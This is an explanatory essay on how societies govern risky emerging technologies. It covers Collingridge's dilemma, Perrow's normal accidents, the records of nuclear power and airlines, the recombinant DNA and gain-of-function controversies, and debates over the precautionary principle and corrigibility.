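Writers on regulation often confuse the dilemma of control with the "pacing problem", which is that law changes more slowly than technology. In 2009 the American writer Larry Downes called it a law of modern life that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Collingridge's dilemma would remain even if a parliament could pass a law in a day, because its members might not know what to prohibit until prohibition had become very expensive. The pacing problem can arise even when everyone already understands the harm, because the law is slow to change.

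Each problem can make the other worse. Suppose that regulators of the first technology in the illustration start drafting a law in year 7, when they know half of the harms. If the law takes five years, it comes into force in year 12, while change is still cheap enough. If it takes eight years, it comes into force in year 15, which is too late. To finish an eight-year process in time, they would have to start drafting before they knew half of the harms.

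*Glass Half Empty*, an essay on Google Glass, argues that privacy law should lag behind technology. Writing, cameras and e-mail all made it easier to record what people did, and the essay suggests that habits of forgiveness can adapt to new devices as well. A law passed while people are first alarmed might ban something they would soon have accepted. But people may accept a device only because it has become too expensive to remove. Google Glass did not reach that point. Google stopped selling it to consumers in 2015, after some bars and cinemas had banned it, so people outside government had exercised some control before legislators did.

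Adam Thierer, an American writer on technology policy, thinks Collingridge's dilemma largely restates the pacing problem, with an implied recommendation to control technologies while they are young. He objects that most scholars who call for such pre-emptive control never say in detail what regulators should do, though he mentions exceptions, such as proposals for a federal robotics commission. He also opposes rules against harms that are still hypothetical, and expects societies to adapt and "muddle through" as they have before.

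The first half of Collingridge's argument supports Thierer, since regulators who don't know what harm a technology will do cannot know which rule would prevent it. The second half counts against him, because entrenchment makes it expensive to adapt later. How well muddling through works also depends on whether the damage lasts. Carbon monoxide in a city street disperses soon after the traffic stops, but lead from old exhaust fumes is still in the soil beside many roads.

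## Which technological risks have been brought under control, and why?

Governments eventually cleaned up most car exhaust pollution but did much less about traffic and suburban sprawl. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, looked for the reasons behind such differences in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016). He separates knowledge conditions from control conditions. Knowledge conditions are what people know about a risk, including which activities cause it and how. Control conditions are people's capacity to act on it, which takes technical skill, capable officials, legal powers and political support. Collingridge expected knowledge to grow as control weakened, but both also vary from one risk to another, and strong control can sometimes make up for weak knowledge.

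### Risks that people have managed fairly well

Most of the successes Parson describes involve harms that arise in familiar ways, such as through pollutants that people already know how to measure and regulate. The US Environmental Protection Agency reports that total emissions of six common air pollutants fell by 78% between 1970 and 2020, while the economy more than tripled.

A second group consists of systems with precaution built in, such as nuclear power stations, airlines and electricity grids. Their risks are less well understood because disasters are rare and have many interacting causes. But a fairly small number of competent organisations run these systems, and almost everyone agrees that they must prevent disasters. These organisations can therefore install backup equipment and train staff without knowing exactly which failure they are guarding against. Parson accepts that some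 of these precautions may be excessive or useless.

His third group covers the risks of research itself, in particle colliders, early genetic engineering and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Knowledge of these risks was even weaker, because experts disagreed about whether any serious danger existed. But public agencies could refuse to fund the work, and the researchers were few enough to know one another and argue in detail.

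### Risks that are harder to manage

Many of the longest environmental disputes began when scientists discovered a new way that something could cause harm. Besides smog and ozone loss, Parson lists acid rain and the build-up of certain chemicals in animals' fat, which the American biologist Rachel Carson publicised in 1962. In the 1990s scientists found that some of the same chemicals also disrupt hormones, at much lower concentrations. By the time scientists make such a discovery, companies usually depend on the product and can use genuine scientific doubt to resist regulation. Parson therefore expects a newly discovered way of causing harm to be a better predictor of delayed regulation than a new technology.

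Other harms depend on how people react to a technology. When cars use less fuel, each mile costs less, so people drive more and can cancel up to a third of the fuel saving. If governments believe they can cool the planet cheaply, they may do less to cut emissions. Regulators then have to influence behaviour, which is harder to monitor than a product and raises more objections about personal freedom. Parson compares this to the long dispute over firearms.

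He includes nanotechnology, synthetic biology and artificial intelligence in his last group, loosely defined technologies. Each name covers many activities with different risks, so a rule for all of them may restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work. Scientists easily got around early laws against cloning because legislators had drawn the laws' boundaries clumsily.

### Are accidents inevitable?

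The American sociologist Charles Perrow thought that built-in precaution could not prevent every disaster. He set out his theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), and it runs roughly as follows:

1. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see, so small failures can combine unexpectedly.
2. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly triggers the next, so operators have little time to work out what is wrong.
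3. In a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, some combination of small failures will eventually cause a disaster before anyone understands it.
4. Extra safety devices do not solve this, because they add parts that can fail and make the system more complex.
5. Therefore serious accidents are inevitable in such systems, however well people run them.

Perrow's main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left their valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve on the reactor then opened, as it should have, but stuck open. A control-room light made the valve appear closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the reactor had too much water when it was losing water, so they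 cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, although none of the failures would have done much damage alone.

Perrow also thought that no organisation could run such a system properly, because operators need freedom to improvise when a system is complex but need to follow central orders immediately when it is tightly coupled. He recommended abandoning nuclear power, restricting research on recombinant DNA, and continuing to improve air travel.

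Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, challenged this in the late 1980s. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, including American aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, and found that their staff switched between the two ways of working. On a carrier, officers give the orders during routine work. When aircraft are landing in quick succession, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the immediate problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Later writers on these organisations tell of a sailor who reported losing a tool on the deck. Commanders sent airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew had found the tool, and publicly praised the sailor the next day. If they had punished him, other sailors might have kept quiet about their mistakes.

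The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at a base in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Sagan found enough incidents like this to conclude that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better, even though no accidental nuclear war had occurred.

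Perrow and the Berkeley group disagree less than they seem to. Perrow claimed that accidents were inevitable but did not say how often they would happen. His theory is consistent with one disaster every ten years or one every ten thousand, and a government deciding whether to build a reactor needs to know which to expect. The Berkeley group showed that organisations can probably make accidents rarer. But they chose organisations that already had good records, so their work does not show how many others could do the same.

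### The record of airlines and nuclear power

Airlines provide the best evidence that people can make a complex system much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimate that a passenger's chance of being killed fell from about 1 in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Flying became safer partly because engines and navigation improved and partly because the industry learned from small failures. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. In 1976 the United States set up a confidential system for anyone in aviation to report such incidents so that everyone could learn from them.

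This learning can still fail. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after new software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. The software was a change to a familiar design, and Parson warns that knowledge is weakest just after such changes. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of more than 15,000 occasions since late 2021 when helicopters and airliners came close to each other near that airport, but nobody had acted adequately on these warnings.

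The nuclear record is harder to judge. Commercial reactors have run for a total of roughly 20,000 years, and three accidents have destroyed five reactors: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is about one reactor destroyed for every 4,000 years of operation. At that rate, a world with 400 reactors would lose about one every ten years. Operators have learned from accidents, so the past rate may overstate the present danger.

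Parson judges nuclear power's record mainly by deaths. He reports that radiation from Three Mile Island will probably kill nobody. He puts the death toll from Fukushima at about fifty, all from the evacuation rather than radiation. Japanese authorities, however, have since attributed more than 2,300 deaths in the prefecture to the hardships that followed the disaster. About 35 people died soon after the Chernobyl accident, and he cites a projection of about 4,000 later cancer deaths.

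He compares these figures with an estimate that pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed 23,600 people in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010. He suggests that if the United States had replaced all these stations with Chernobyl-style reactors, with Soviet operators and emergency procedures, it could have had three Chernobyls a year and still saved thousands of lives. Three would kill about 12,100 people, so the claim is right for 2004, when about 11,500 lives would have been saved. In 2010 the saving would have been only about 1,100.

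The comparison also depends on the projection used. In 2006 the World Health Organization applied the figure of 4,000 deaths only to the 600,000 or so most exposed people, and allowed for up to 5,000 more among others in the contaminated regions. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues estimated about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065. By that estimate, one accident like Chernobyl every year would have killed more people than coal did in 2010. All these projections assume a straight-line relationship between radiation dose and cancer.

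Coal pollution has itself come under much better control. Lucas Henneman and colleagues (2023) estimate that it killed more than 43,000 Americans aged 65 and over a year in 1999–2007 and about 1,600 in 2020, after many power stations had fitted filters or closed. The comparison with coal is a good argument for having preferred nuclear power twenty years ago, but it does not show that nuclear operators had their own risks under control, because a smaller risk can still be badly managed. Parson himself considers nuclear waste and the diversion of material for weapons unresolved problems.

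### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s the American biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Because the virus causes tumours in rodents, colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

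In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold back from two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria abilities that they naturally lacked, either to resist antibiotics or to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The pause was voluntary, and scientists appear to have respected it.

About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They agreed to let most of the work resume with precautions that matched its estimated risk. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. But they advised against the most dangerous experiments, such as copying genes from highly infectious organisms.

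In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines. Scientists then tested some of their fears. In one experiment they put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus. Other scientists found that the standard laboratory strain was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and again in 1980, and by the early 1980s researchers could do most routine experiments without special approval.

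Scientists and the NIH began with strict rules for recombinant DNA research because they knew little about its risks, and relaxed them as they learned more, before many laboratories or companies depended on the technique. This order made Collingridge's dilemma much less severe than it was for cars. The NIH could bind only the institutions it funded, but most companies followed its rules voluntarily. Critics object that the scientists at Asilomar had an interest in resuming their work, and that they left biological weapons and human genetic modification off the agenda.

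NIH now proposes to replace the guidelines, which apply mainly to genetic modification, with a policy that applies to biological hazards in general. The draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover natural pathogens and toxins as well as genetically modified organisms, and would require less paperwork for low-risk work.

### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger abilities. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States each reported altering the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to learn how a natural pandemic might begin, but critics feared that an accident would start one.

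Unlike Berg, these scientists had already done the experiments when the dispute began. The French virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing opponent of such work, claims, most fully in *The Fauci factor*, that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits beforehand. Flu researchers voluntarily paused the work for a year from January 2012. The American government stopped funding some of it in October 2014 and allowed funding again, under a new review system, in December 2017. Parson, writing during that second pause, treated the case as undecided.

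Controls then became much stricter. A presidential order of May 2025 suspended federally funded work that might be dangerous, and in July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Research meets this definition if it aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or reviving an extinct one, and could seriously harm society. If the work has only the potential for such an outcome, an independent board reviews it before an agency may fund it. Scientists who find that their work may have become dangerous must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours, or risk losing federal funding for up to five years.

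The prohibition also covers mirror organisms, which would be built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Nobody has made one, so this is an attempt to control a technology before it exists.

The American Society for Microbiology objects that a ban carries its own risk because it will make outbreaks harder to respond to, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that some supporters of tighter rules fear the vague wording will leave scientists unsure what the government will fund. But Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the case-by-case review of doubtful experiments, since no list could cover everything biologists might try. A precise list is also easier to get around, although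 scientists would find it easier to follow. In November 2026, work that NIH had identified as potentially dangerous was still on hold until the agency set its detailed requirements, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a summary of regulatory changes.

Biologists could settle much of the dispute over recombinant DNA by experiment, which helps explain why the two cases have gone in opposite directions. Nobody can ethically test whether a laboratory-made flu virus would spread among people, so those who disagreed about the danger at the start mostly still do.

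### Control or luck?

Parson warns that a few decades may be too short to count a system as a success when its disasters are rare. For risks from research, he adds that expert assessments may have been little more than a ceremony, and that each decision to proceed may have meant "taking a perilous step and simply being lucky".

Nuclear reactors have run for a combined total of about 20,000 years without an accident worse than Chernobyl. With 95% confidence, this excludes a chance of such an accident above about 3 in 20,000 per reactor per year. But at that rate, 400 reactors would still have one about every 17 years. Anyone who thinks such accidents are much rarer has to rely on engineering arguments, such as Parson's view that Chernobyl was close to the worst case.

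Luck is even harder to rule out for risks from research. If recombinant DNA and the colliders had each carried a reckless 10% chance of catastrophe, there would still have been an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) that neither would cause one. The later experiments with bacteria are therefore better evidence about recombinant DNA than the absence of a disaster. They suggest that the risk was low, but also that some of the early precautions were unnecessary.

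Research on pathogens has also had accidents. An article in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, describes laboratory leaks as "not uncommon". In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from a laboratory in Beijing, infecting nine people and killing one. Scientists and governments still disagree about whether the covid-19 pandemic began with a laboratory accident. If it did, that accident was the worst failure of control in this field and led to millions of deaths.

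Parson's choice of cases may also favour success. He began with risks that people had managed well or badly and then looked for what each group had in common. He does not claim that his groups are complete or clearly separate, which makes it easy to move an awkward case from one to another. A fairer test would be to identify the features first and then see how other technologies with those features turned out.

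### Which features predict control

Four features recur in the successes: people know how the harm occurs, few organisations operate the technology, small failures are frequent enough to learn from, and a public funder can withhold money. The American space shuttle, which Parson does not discuss, had all four and is a useful test case. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Technology | Known route of harm | Few operators | Frequent small failures | Public funding to withhold | Result |
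|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution from industry and cars | Mostly | No | Harm is continuous | Rarely | Large fall after long delays |
| Airlines | Mostly | Many airlines, few aircraft makers | Yes | Rarely | Risk per boarding down about 97% |
| Nuclear power | Partly | Yes | Yes | In some countries | Three major accidents |
| Recombinant DNA in the 1970s | No | Yes | No | Yes | No known disaster |
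| Gain-of-function research | Partly | Fairly few | Yes, but often hidden | Partly | Still disputed |
| Space shuttle | Yes | One | Yes | Yes | Two of 135 flights lost |

The shuttle's record shows that the four features are not enough. Before the *Challenger* disaster of 1986, engineers had repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals that eventually failed. The shuttle had always returned safely, so managers came to regard the damage as acceptable. Managers similarly came to accept that pieces of foam broke off the fuel tank, and one of those pieces fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003. Small failures help only if people treat them as warnings, as the commanders did on the aircraft carrier.

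A known route of harm seems to be the most dependable of the four, because regulators can use it even when a technology has millions of users, but it does not guarantee success. Parson cites work by Donald Ludwig and colleagues on fisheries, where everyone knows that overfishing destroys the stock. The exact limit is unknown, however, and political pressure leads officials to choose optimistic estimates.

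Having few operators and a public funder matters most when people don't yet know how a technology could cause harm, because it makes it possible to hold the technology back while they investigate. That advantage can disappear as a technology becomes cheaper. In 2016 Parson noted that hobbyists could already buy basic gene-editing kits for about $200. The U.S. government concedes that it would need further legislation to stop dangerous gain-of-function research at every American organisation, since the threat of losing federal funding doesn't affect laboratories that receive none.

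## How should one decide when consequences cannot be foreseen?

Biologists paused their recombinant DNA experiments because they could name the harm they feared. Often nobody can name the harm, but people still have to decide whether to go ahead. The two main answers are precaution and corrigibility. Precaution means acting against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. Corrigibility is Collingridge's term for how easily people can find and correct a mistaken decision. They often lead to the same choice, but they can differ when a precaution is hard to reverse or when an easily reversed decision has irreversible effects.

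### Jonas's heuristics of fear

When humanity's survival is at stake, Jonas advised giving the worse forecast more weight, as part of a method he called the "heuristics of fear". A heuristic is a rule of thumb for finding something out, and Jonas thought fear helps people find out what they value. "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want," he wrote (quoted in Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015, *The Heuristics of Fear*). Someone who has never asked what makes human life worth preserving may find out by imagining its loss.

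Jonas based the duty to avoid the loss on the claims that life has value in itself and that there can be no responsibility in the world without human beings. He concluded that their first responsibility is to make sure that humanity continues. Franzini Tibaldeo emphasises that fear only alerts people to this duty. Jonas called fear a useful first word in the search for the good, but not the last, and warned against letting it paralyse action. Some readers have accused him of favouring an ecological dictatorship, but Franzini Tibaldeo replies that Jonas raised that possibility as something to avoid.

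The heuristics of fear are limited by what people can picture. In 1930 a family had good reason to fear ammonia leaking from its refrigerator and no reason to fear CFCs, so the heuristics would have favoured CFCs. Jonas's rule, like Ihde's rule about first signs of harm, needs a way to exclude groundless fears, such as the worry about fast trains.

### Weak and strong precaution

Governments adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. They agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This is a weak version, because it rules out one excuse for delay without requiring anyone to act. The World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, is stricter. Under it,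 an activity should not proceed unless its potential harmful effects are fully understood.

The Rio version of the precautionary principle is worth stating, even though few people would openly defend waiting for full certainty, because manufacturers of asbestos and leaded petrol benefited for decades from demands for more proof. The larger problem is the phrase "cost-effective". Officials cannot judge whether a measure is worth its cost without some idea of how much harm it will prevent, and they often lack this.

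Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, accepted the weak version but argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong one is useless. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The strong version forbids any course of action that might cause serious harm, until somebody shows that it is safe.
2. Regulating a technology may cause serious harm, and so may leaving it alone.
3. Therefore the strong version forbids both.
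4. It seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the others.

In one of his examples, a regulator keeps a drug off the market until its safety is certain. This protects patients from side effects, but others may die waiting for the drug. Similarly, a country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal.

A defender could reject step 2 by saying the principle covers only harms from new technologies. The principle would then give clear guidance, but it would also favour whatever was already in use, which in 1930 meant the refrigerants ammonia and sulphur dioxide.

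### When to plan for the worst case

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who writes on climate change, tried to rescue the principle by restricting it. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006) he built on a rule called maximin, which tells people to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He took most of his conditions for using it from the American philosopher John Rawls:

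1. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have possible outcomes that they could not accept.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Suppose a company wants to replace a safe refrigerant with a slightly cheaper gas that might damage the atmosphere. The scores below are invented.

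| | The gas is harmless | The gas damages the atmosphere |
|---|---|---|
| **Sell the new gas** | 10 | −1,000 |
| **Keep the old refrigerant** | 8 | 8 |

Maximin selects the old refrigerant, because its worst score is 8 and the gas's is −1,000. If scientists have a credible reason to suspect damage, all four conditions hold. Comparing expected scores instead requires the probability of damage, *p*. Selling the gas has an expected score of 10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, or 10 − 1,010*p*, which is above 8 only if *p* is below about 0.2%. The two methods therefore disagree only when damage is that unlikely, and under the first condition nobody knows whether it is.

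Now suppose the old refrigerant is poisonous, so that keeping it scores −300 whatever the new gas does. Under maximin, the regulators should still keep it, since −300 is better than −1,000. But the second condition no longer holds, because the possible gain from switching is now 310 points. Gardiner's principle therefore doesn't apply, and the regulators have to decide some other way. If they compare average results, they should allow the new gas unless the chance of damage is above about 31%.

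This answers Sunstein's objection, since a principle that applies only when there is an acceptable safe option cannot forbid every option. He and Gardiner also disagree less than they seem to, because Sunstein allowed worst-case reasoning about some catastrophes with unknown probabilities. But the restriction means that the principle doesn't help in the second version of the example, which is more like the choice people actually faced in 1930.

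The fourth condition is necessary because anyone can invent a story in which a precaution leads to disaster. But the condition also excludes harms that nobody has thought of. No chemist in 1930 would have listed ozone loss as a realistic outcome, so Gardiner's principle can help under uncertainty but not under ignorance.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, questions whether there is a single principle of precaution. It instead proposes a handful of precautionary practices from navigation and argues that nobody can rank them as weaker or stronger. For example, a captain might slow down in fog or post an extra lookout. Both are cautious, but neither is a stricter form of the other. Slowing down also gives the crew more time to correct their course, which is close to what Collingridge recommended.

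Another possibility is to give the worst case extra weight without ignoring the other outcomes. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) compares two justifications for this. One is ambiguity-aversion, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities. The other is risk-avoidance, giving bad outcomes more weight even when their probabilities are known. The paper favours risk-avoidance. In the first example, suppose scientists established that the chance of damage was 1 in 1,000. Selling the gas would then have an expected score of about 9, so someone who was cautious only because the probability was unknown could sell it. A risk-avoider who treated that chance as 1 in 100 would get a score of about −0.1 and keep the old refrigerant.

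### Eighty-eight supposed false alarms

Critics of precaution say it leads governments to regulate many harmless things. While preparing its first volume of case histories, the European Environment Agency invited industry representatives to submit examples of this and received no suitable ones. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms.

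They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk didn't exist. Four cases passed:

- the American swine flu campaign of 1976;
- saccharin;
- food irradiation;
- southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease.

In the swine flu campaign, doctors vaccinated more than 40 million Americans against an epidemic that never came, and some people died as a result. The saccharin alarm began when rats fed large amounts of the sweetener developed bladder tumours. The United States required warning labels from 1977 until 2000, by which time researchers had found that the process that caused the tumours in rats does not occur in people.

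About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks. One was acid rain, which critics had called practically harmless to American forests. A federal research programme found in 1996 that it had damaged sensitive spruce and fir forests at high altitudes. The evidence on another third was still unsettled. The rest included alarms that no regulator had acted on and cases where reducing one risk had increased another.

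Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that the fear of them is misplaced. Their study is good evidence against the critics' list, because critics had every reason to pick the clearest examples of needless regulation, yet the danger was real in about a third of them. But the study doesn't show that only 4 in 88 precautionary measures prove unnecessary. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to sample the measures themselves, including the many that nobody has criticised.

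The definition also makes false alarms hard to confirm, because it is difficult to prove that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner mention that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. They put mobile phones among the unsettled cases in 2013, but a 2024 review that the organization commissioned found no link between them and brain cancer. Some of the unsettled third may therefore turn out to be false alarms.

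Hansen and Tickner's definition excludes some alarms that caused harm. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism does not count, because no regulator acted on it. But many British parents refused the vaccine, and measles returned. Hansen and Tickner also set aside trade-offs between risks, which worry Sunstein most, so he could accept all their findings and still hold that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance.

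The harm from wrongly restricting a technology is also easier to see than the harm from wrongly allowing it. The European Environment Agency notes that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and short-term and fall on identifiable people, while the harm from failing to act is spread out and comes later. A company that has to withdraw a product knows what it has lost, but people who would have become ill thirty years later never find out that the withdrawal protected them.

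### Collingridge's criteria

Collingridge didn't think better forecasts would solve the dilemma of control. He advised people to assume that they will make mistakes and to prefer decisions that make mistakes cheap. Genus and Stirling describe several criteria that he used:

- **Low control cost.** Control cost is the cost of applying a remedy once a decision proves mistaken. If nobody can estimate it in advance, options with low fixed costs are safer, because less money is lost if people abandon them.
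- **Quick response.** People should be able to discover and correct a mistake in a short time.
- **Insensitivity to error.** A wrong choice should turn out only slightly worse than the right one would have been.
- **Options kept open.** People should avoid depending on a single technology, so that they have something else to turn to.
- **Escape from the hedging circle.** Planners should not let generous forecasts create the demand that seems to justify them.

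Collingridge based this approach on Popper's fallibilism, the view that people can never be certain they are right and that they make progress by finding their errors. He rejected the view, which he called justificationist, that a decision is rational only if someone can fully justify it beforehand. Popper wanted scientists to try to refute their theories, and Collingridge wanted society to look for faults in its technologies in much the same way. The comparison is imperfect, because a scientist can drop a refuted theory with little loss, but a faulty technology may already have killed people by the time anyone finds the fault.

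Collingridge also drew on Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, who argued in 1959 that governments do best by "muddling through", making small changes to existing policy while the affected groups bargain and adjust to one another. No planner has to understand the whole problem, and a bad step is small enough to reverse. Collingridge went further and advised people to avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. Thierer also expects societies to muddle through, but he trusts people to adapt to the technologies that arrive. Collingridge demanded more, because he wanted people to choose technologies that leave room to adapt.

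He expected resistance from two sources. Competition to improve one design may lead firms or countries to stop considering others. Experts who work for large organisations tend to be too optimistic about their employers' projects, and secrecy protects their claims from criticism. He therefore thought it useful for experts to disagree in public.

Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation often cite Collingridge's dilemma but rarely engage with his answers to it. They give examples rather than a count of citations, but the complaint is plausible because the dilemma is much easier to summarise than his book-length answers. They also criticise Collingridge, who wanted the groups affected by a technology to share power over it, each with a veto, but didn't explain how to identify these groups or give them real influence. A veto can also protect an entrenched technology,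 because its owners are an affected group too.

### One large power station or ten small ones

Suppose planners forecast that a region will need another 1,000 megawatts of electricity in ten years. They can build one large station for $2 billion. It takes all ten years to build, and once they start, they must pay for it in full. Or they can build up to ten 100-megawatt stations, ordering them as demand grows. Each small station costs $250 million and takes two years to build.

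Demand then grows by only 400 megawatts. If the planners chose small stations, they need four, but they will have ordered a fifth by the time they notice the slowdown. All these figures are invented.

| | Demand grows by 1,000 MW | Demand grows by 400 MW |
|---|---|---|
| **One large station** | $2,000 million | $2,000 million |
| **Small stations** | $2,500 million | $1,250 million |

If the forecast is right, the small stations cost $500 million more, because each unit of capacity is more expensive. If demand falls short, they save $750 million. Let *q* be the probability that demand falls short. The expected cost of the small stations, in millions of dollars, is 2,500 − 1,250*q*, which is below the large station's 2,000 if *q* is above 0.4. So the planners should choose the large station only if they are at least 60% confident in their forecast.

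Collingridge distrusted such calculations because planners who don't know the future can't honestly supply *q*. He could make the same point without *q* by comparing how much each choice can lose. If demand is low, the large station costs $1,000 million more than the four small ones that would have been enough. The most that choosing the small stations can lose is an extra $500 million, when demand is high, so they are less sensitive to error.

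The hedging circle can hide the error made with a large station, because its owner has 600 megawatts to spare and a good reason to encourage electric heating. Small stations also give planners less reason to forecast generously, since they fear a shortage they can fix in two years less than one that lasts ten.

Something like this happened in Washington State, where planners in the 1970s expected electricity demand to grow fast and began five nuclear power stations. Demand grew much more slowly, costs rose, and in 1983 the public agency responsible defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two unfinished stations. It completed only one of the five. Bent Flyvbjerg, who collects data on large projects, has found that nuclear power stations cost on average 120% more than planned and solar power projects only 1% more. This supports Collingridge's view of large units, at least on construction costs.

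Small units are not always easier to control, however. A car is cheap and quick to build and lasts perhaps fifteen years, yet cars became entrenched because roads, suburbs and jobs came to depend on them. Small units may also have many owners, which makes a technology harder to hold back, as with hobbyists' gene-editing kits.

### Where precaution and corrigibility conflict

Corrigibility requires people to try things. The strong precautionary principle forbids them from trying a technology until they understand its effects, but they can understand many effects, such as the physicians' refusal to use telecare equipment, only by trying it.

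Trial and error works only if people can survive their errors and reverse them. If each of a hundred new technologies carried an independent 1% chance of destroying civilisation, the chance of surviving all hundred would be about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). Surviving would not teach people how to avoid the disaster, and once it happened it would be too late to learn. Jonas's rule is strongest in such cases, because people could not correct the mistake later.

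A technology may also be easy to withdraw even when its effects are hard to reverse. CFC refrigerators were an excellent choice by most of Collingridge's criteria because they were small and cheap, manufacturers could redesign them, and owners replaced them within a couple of decades. But the two most widely used CFCs stay in the atmosphere for roughly 50 and 100 years. Anyone who uses Collingridge's criteria therefore has to ask whether both a decision and its effects are reversible.

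De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, raises two more objections. First, engineers who want to make a technology flexible must already have some idea of what they will need to change, so they still need some foresight. Second, some dangers come from what a technology is for, and making it easy to adjust would not remove them. For example, a large quantum computer, which would do certain calculations very quickly, could break much of the encryption that now protects data.

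Precaution sometimes requires large changes. Preventing severe climate change requires countries to replace most of their energy supply within a few decades, which Genus and Stirling accept is hard to reconcile with Collingridge's preference for small steps. They reply that many small changes can add up to a large one. Solar power partly supports this, since manufacturers and households have expanded it very quickly one panel at a time, but long-distance power lines and new railways are harder to build in small steps.

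The two approaches work best together when people use precaution to exclude trials whose failure could be catastrophic or permanent, and Collingridge's criteria to choose among the rest. The scientists at Asilomar did roughly this. Some AI companies have taken a related approach by promising stronger safeguards once a system reaches a stated level of capability. But people still have to judge which failures could be catastrophic, and they may get this wrong when they don't know what the possible consequences are.

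### Preparing for several futures

Since the 2000s, researchers have proposed ways to think ahead without predicting a single outcome. David Guston, an American political scientist, uses the term "anticipatory governance" for a society's ability to manage new technologies while it still can. He thinks this takes three things:

- foresight, in the sense of considering several plausible futures;
- engagement with the public;
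- integration, which means getting social scientists and natural scientists to work together during research.

European writers developed the similar idea of responsible innovation. In the version Genus and Stirling describe, researchers explore possible effects, listen to a wide range of people, examine their own aims and assumptions, and change course in response. The last step matters most, because the others affect a technology only if researchers change course. Genus and Stirling fear that in practice officials first decide to introduce a technology and then consult the public about how to do it. They also object that the European Union has treated innovation as good in general, without asking which kinds are better.

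Van de Poel's proposal is closer to Collingridge's. In 2016 he listed sixteen conditions for treating the introduction of a technology as a responsible social experiment. Several concern safety and learning. There must be no other reasonable way to learn about the technology's effects, and the people in charge must monitor those effects, contain the risks, expand gradually, avoid lock-in, and be able and willing to stop. Other conditions, which come from medical ethics, are that the people exposed should know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw, and that its risks and benefits should be fairly shared.

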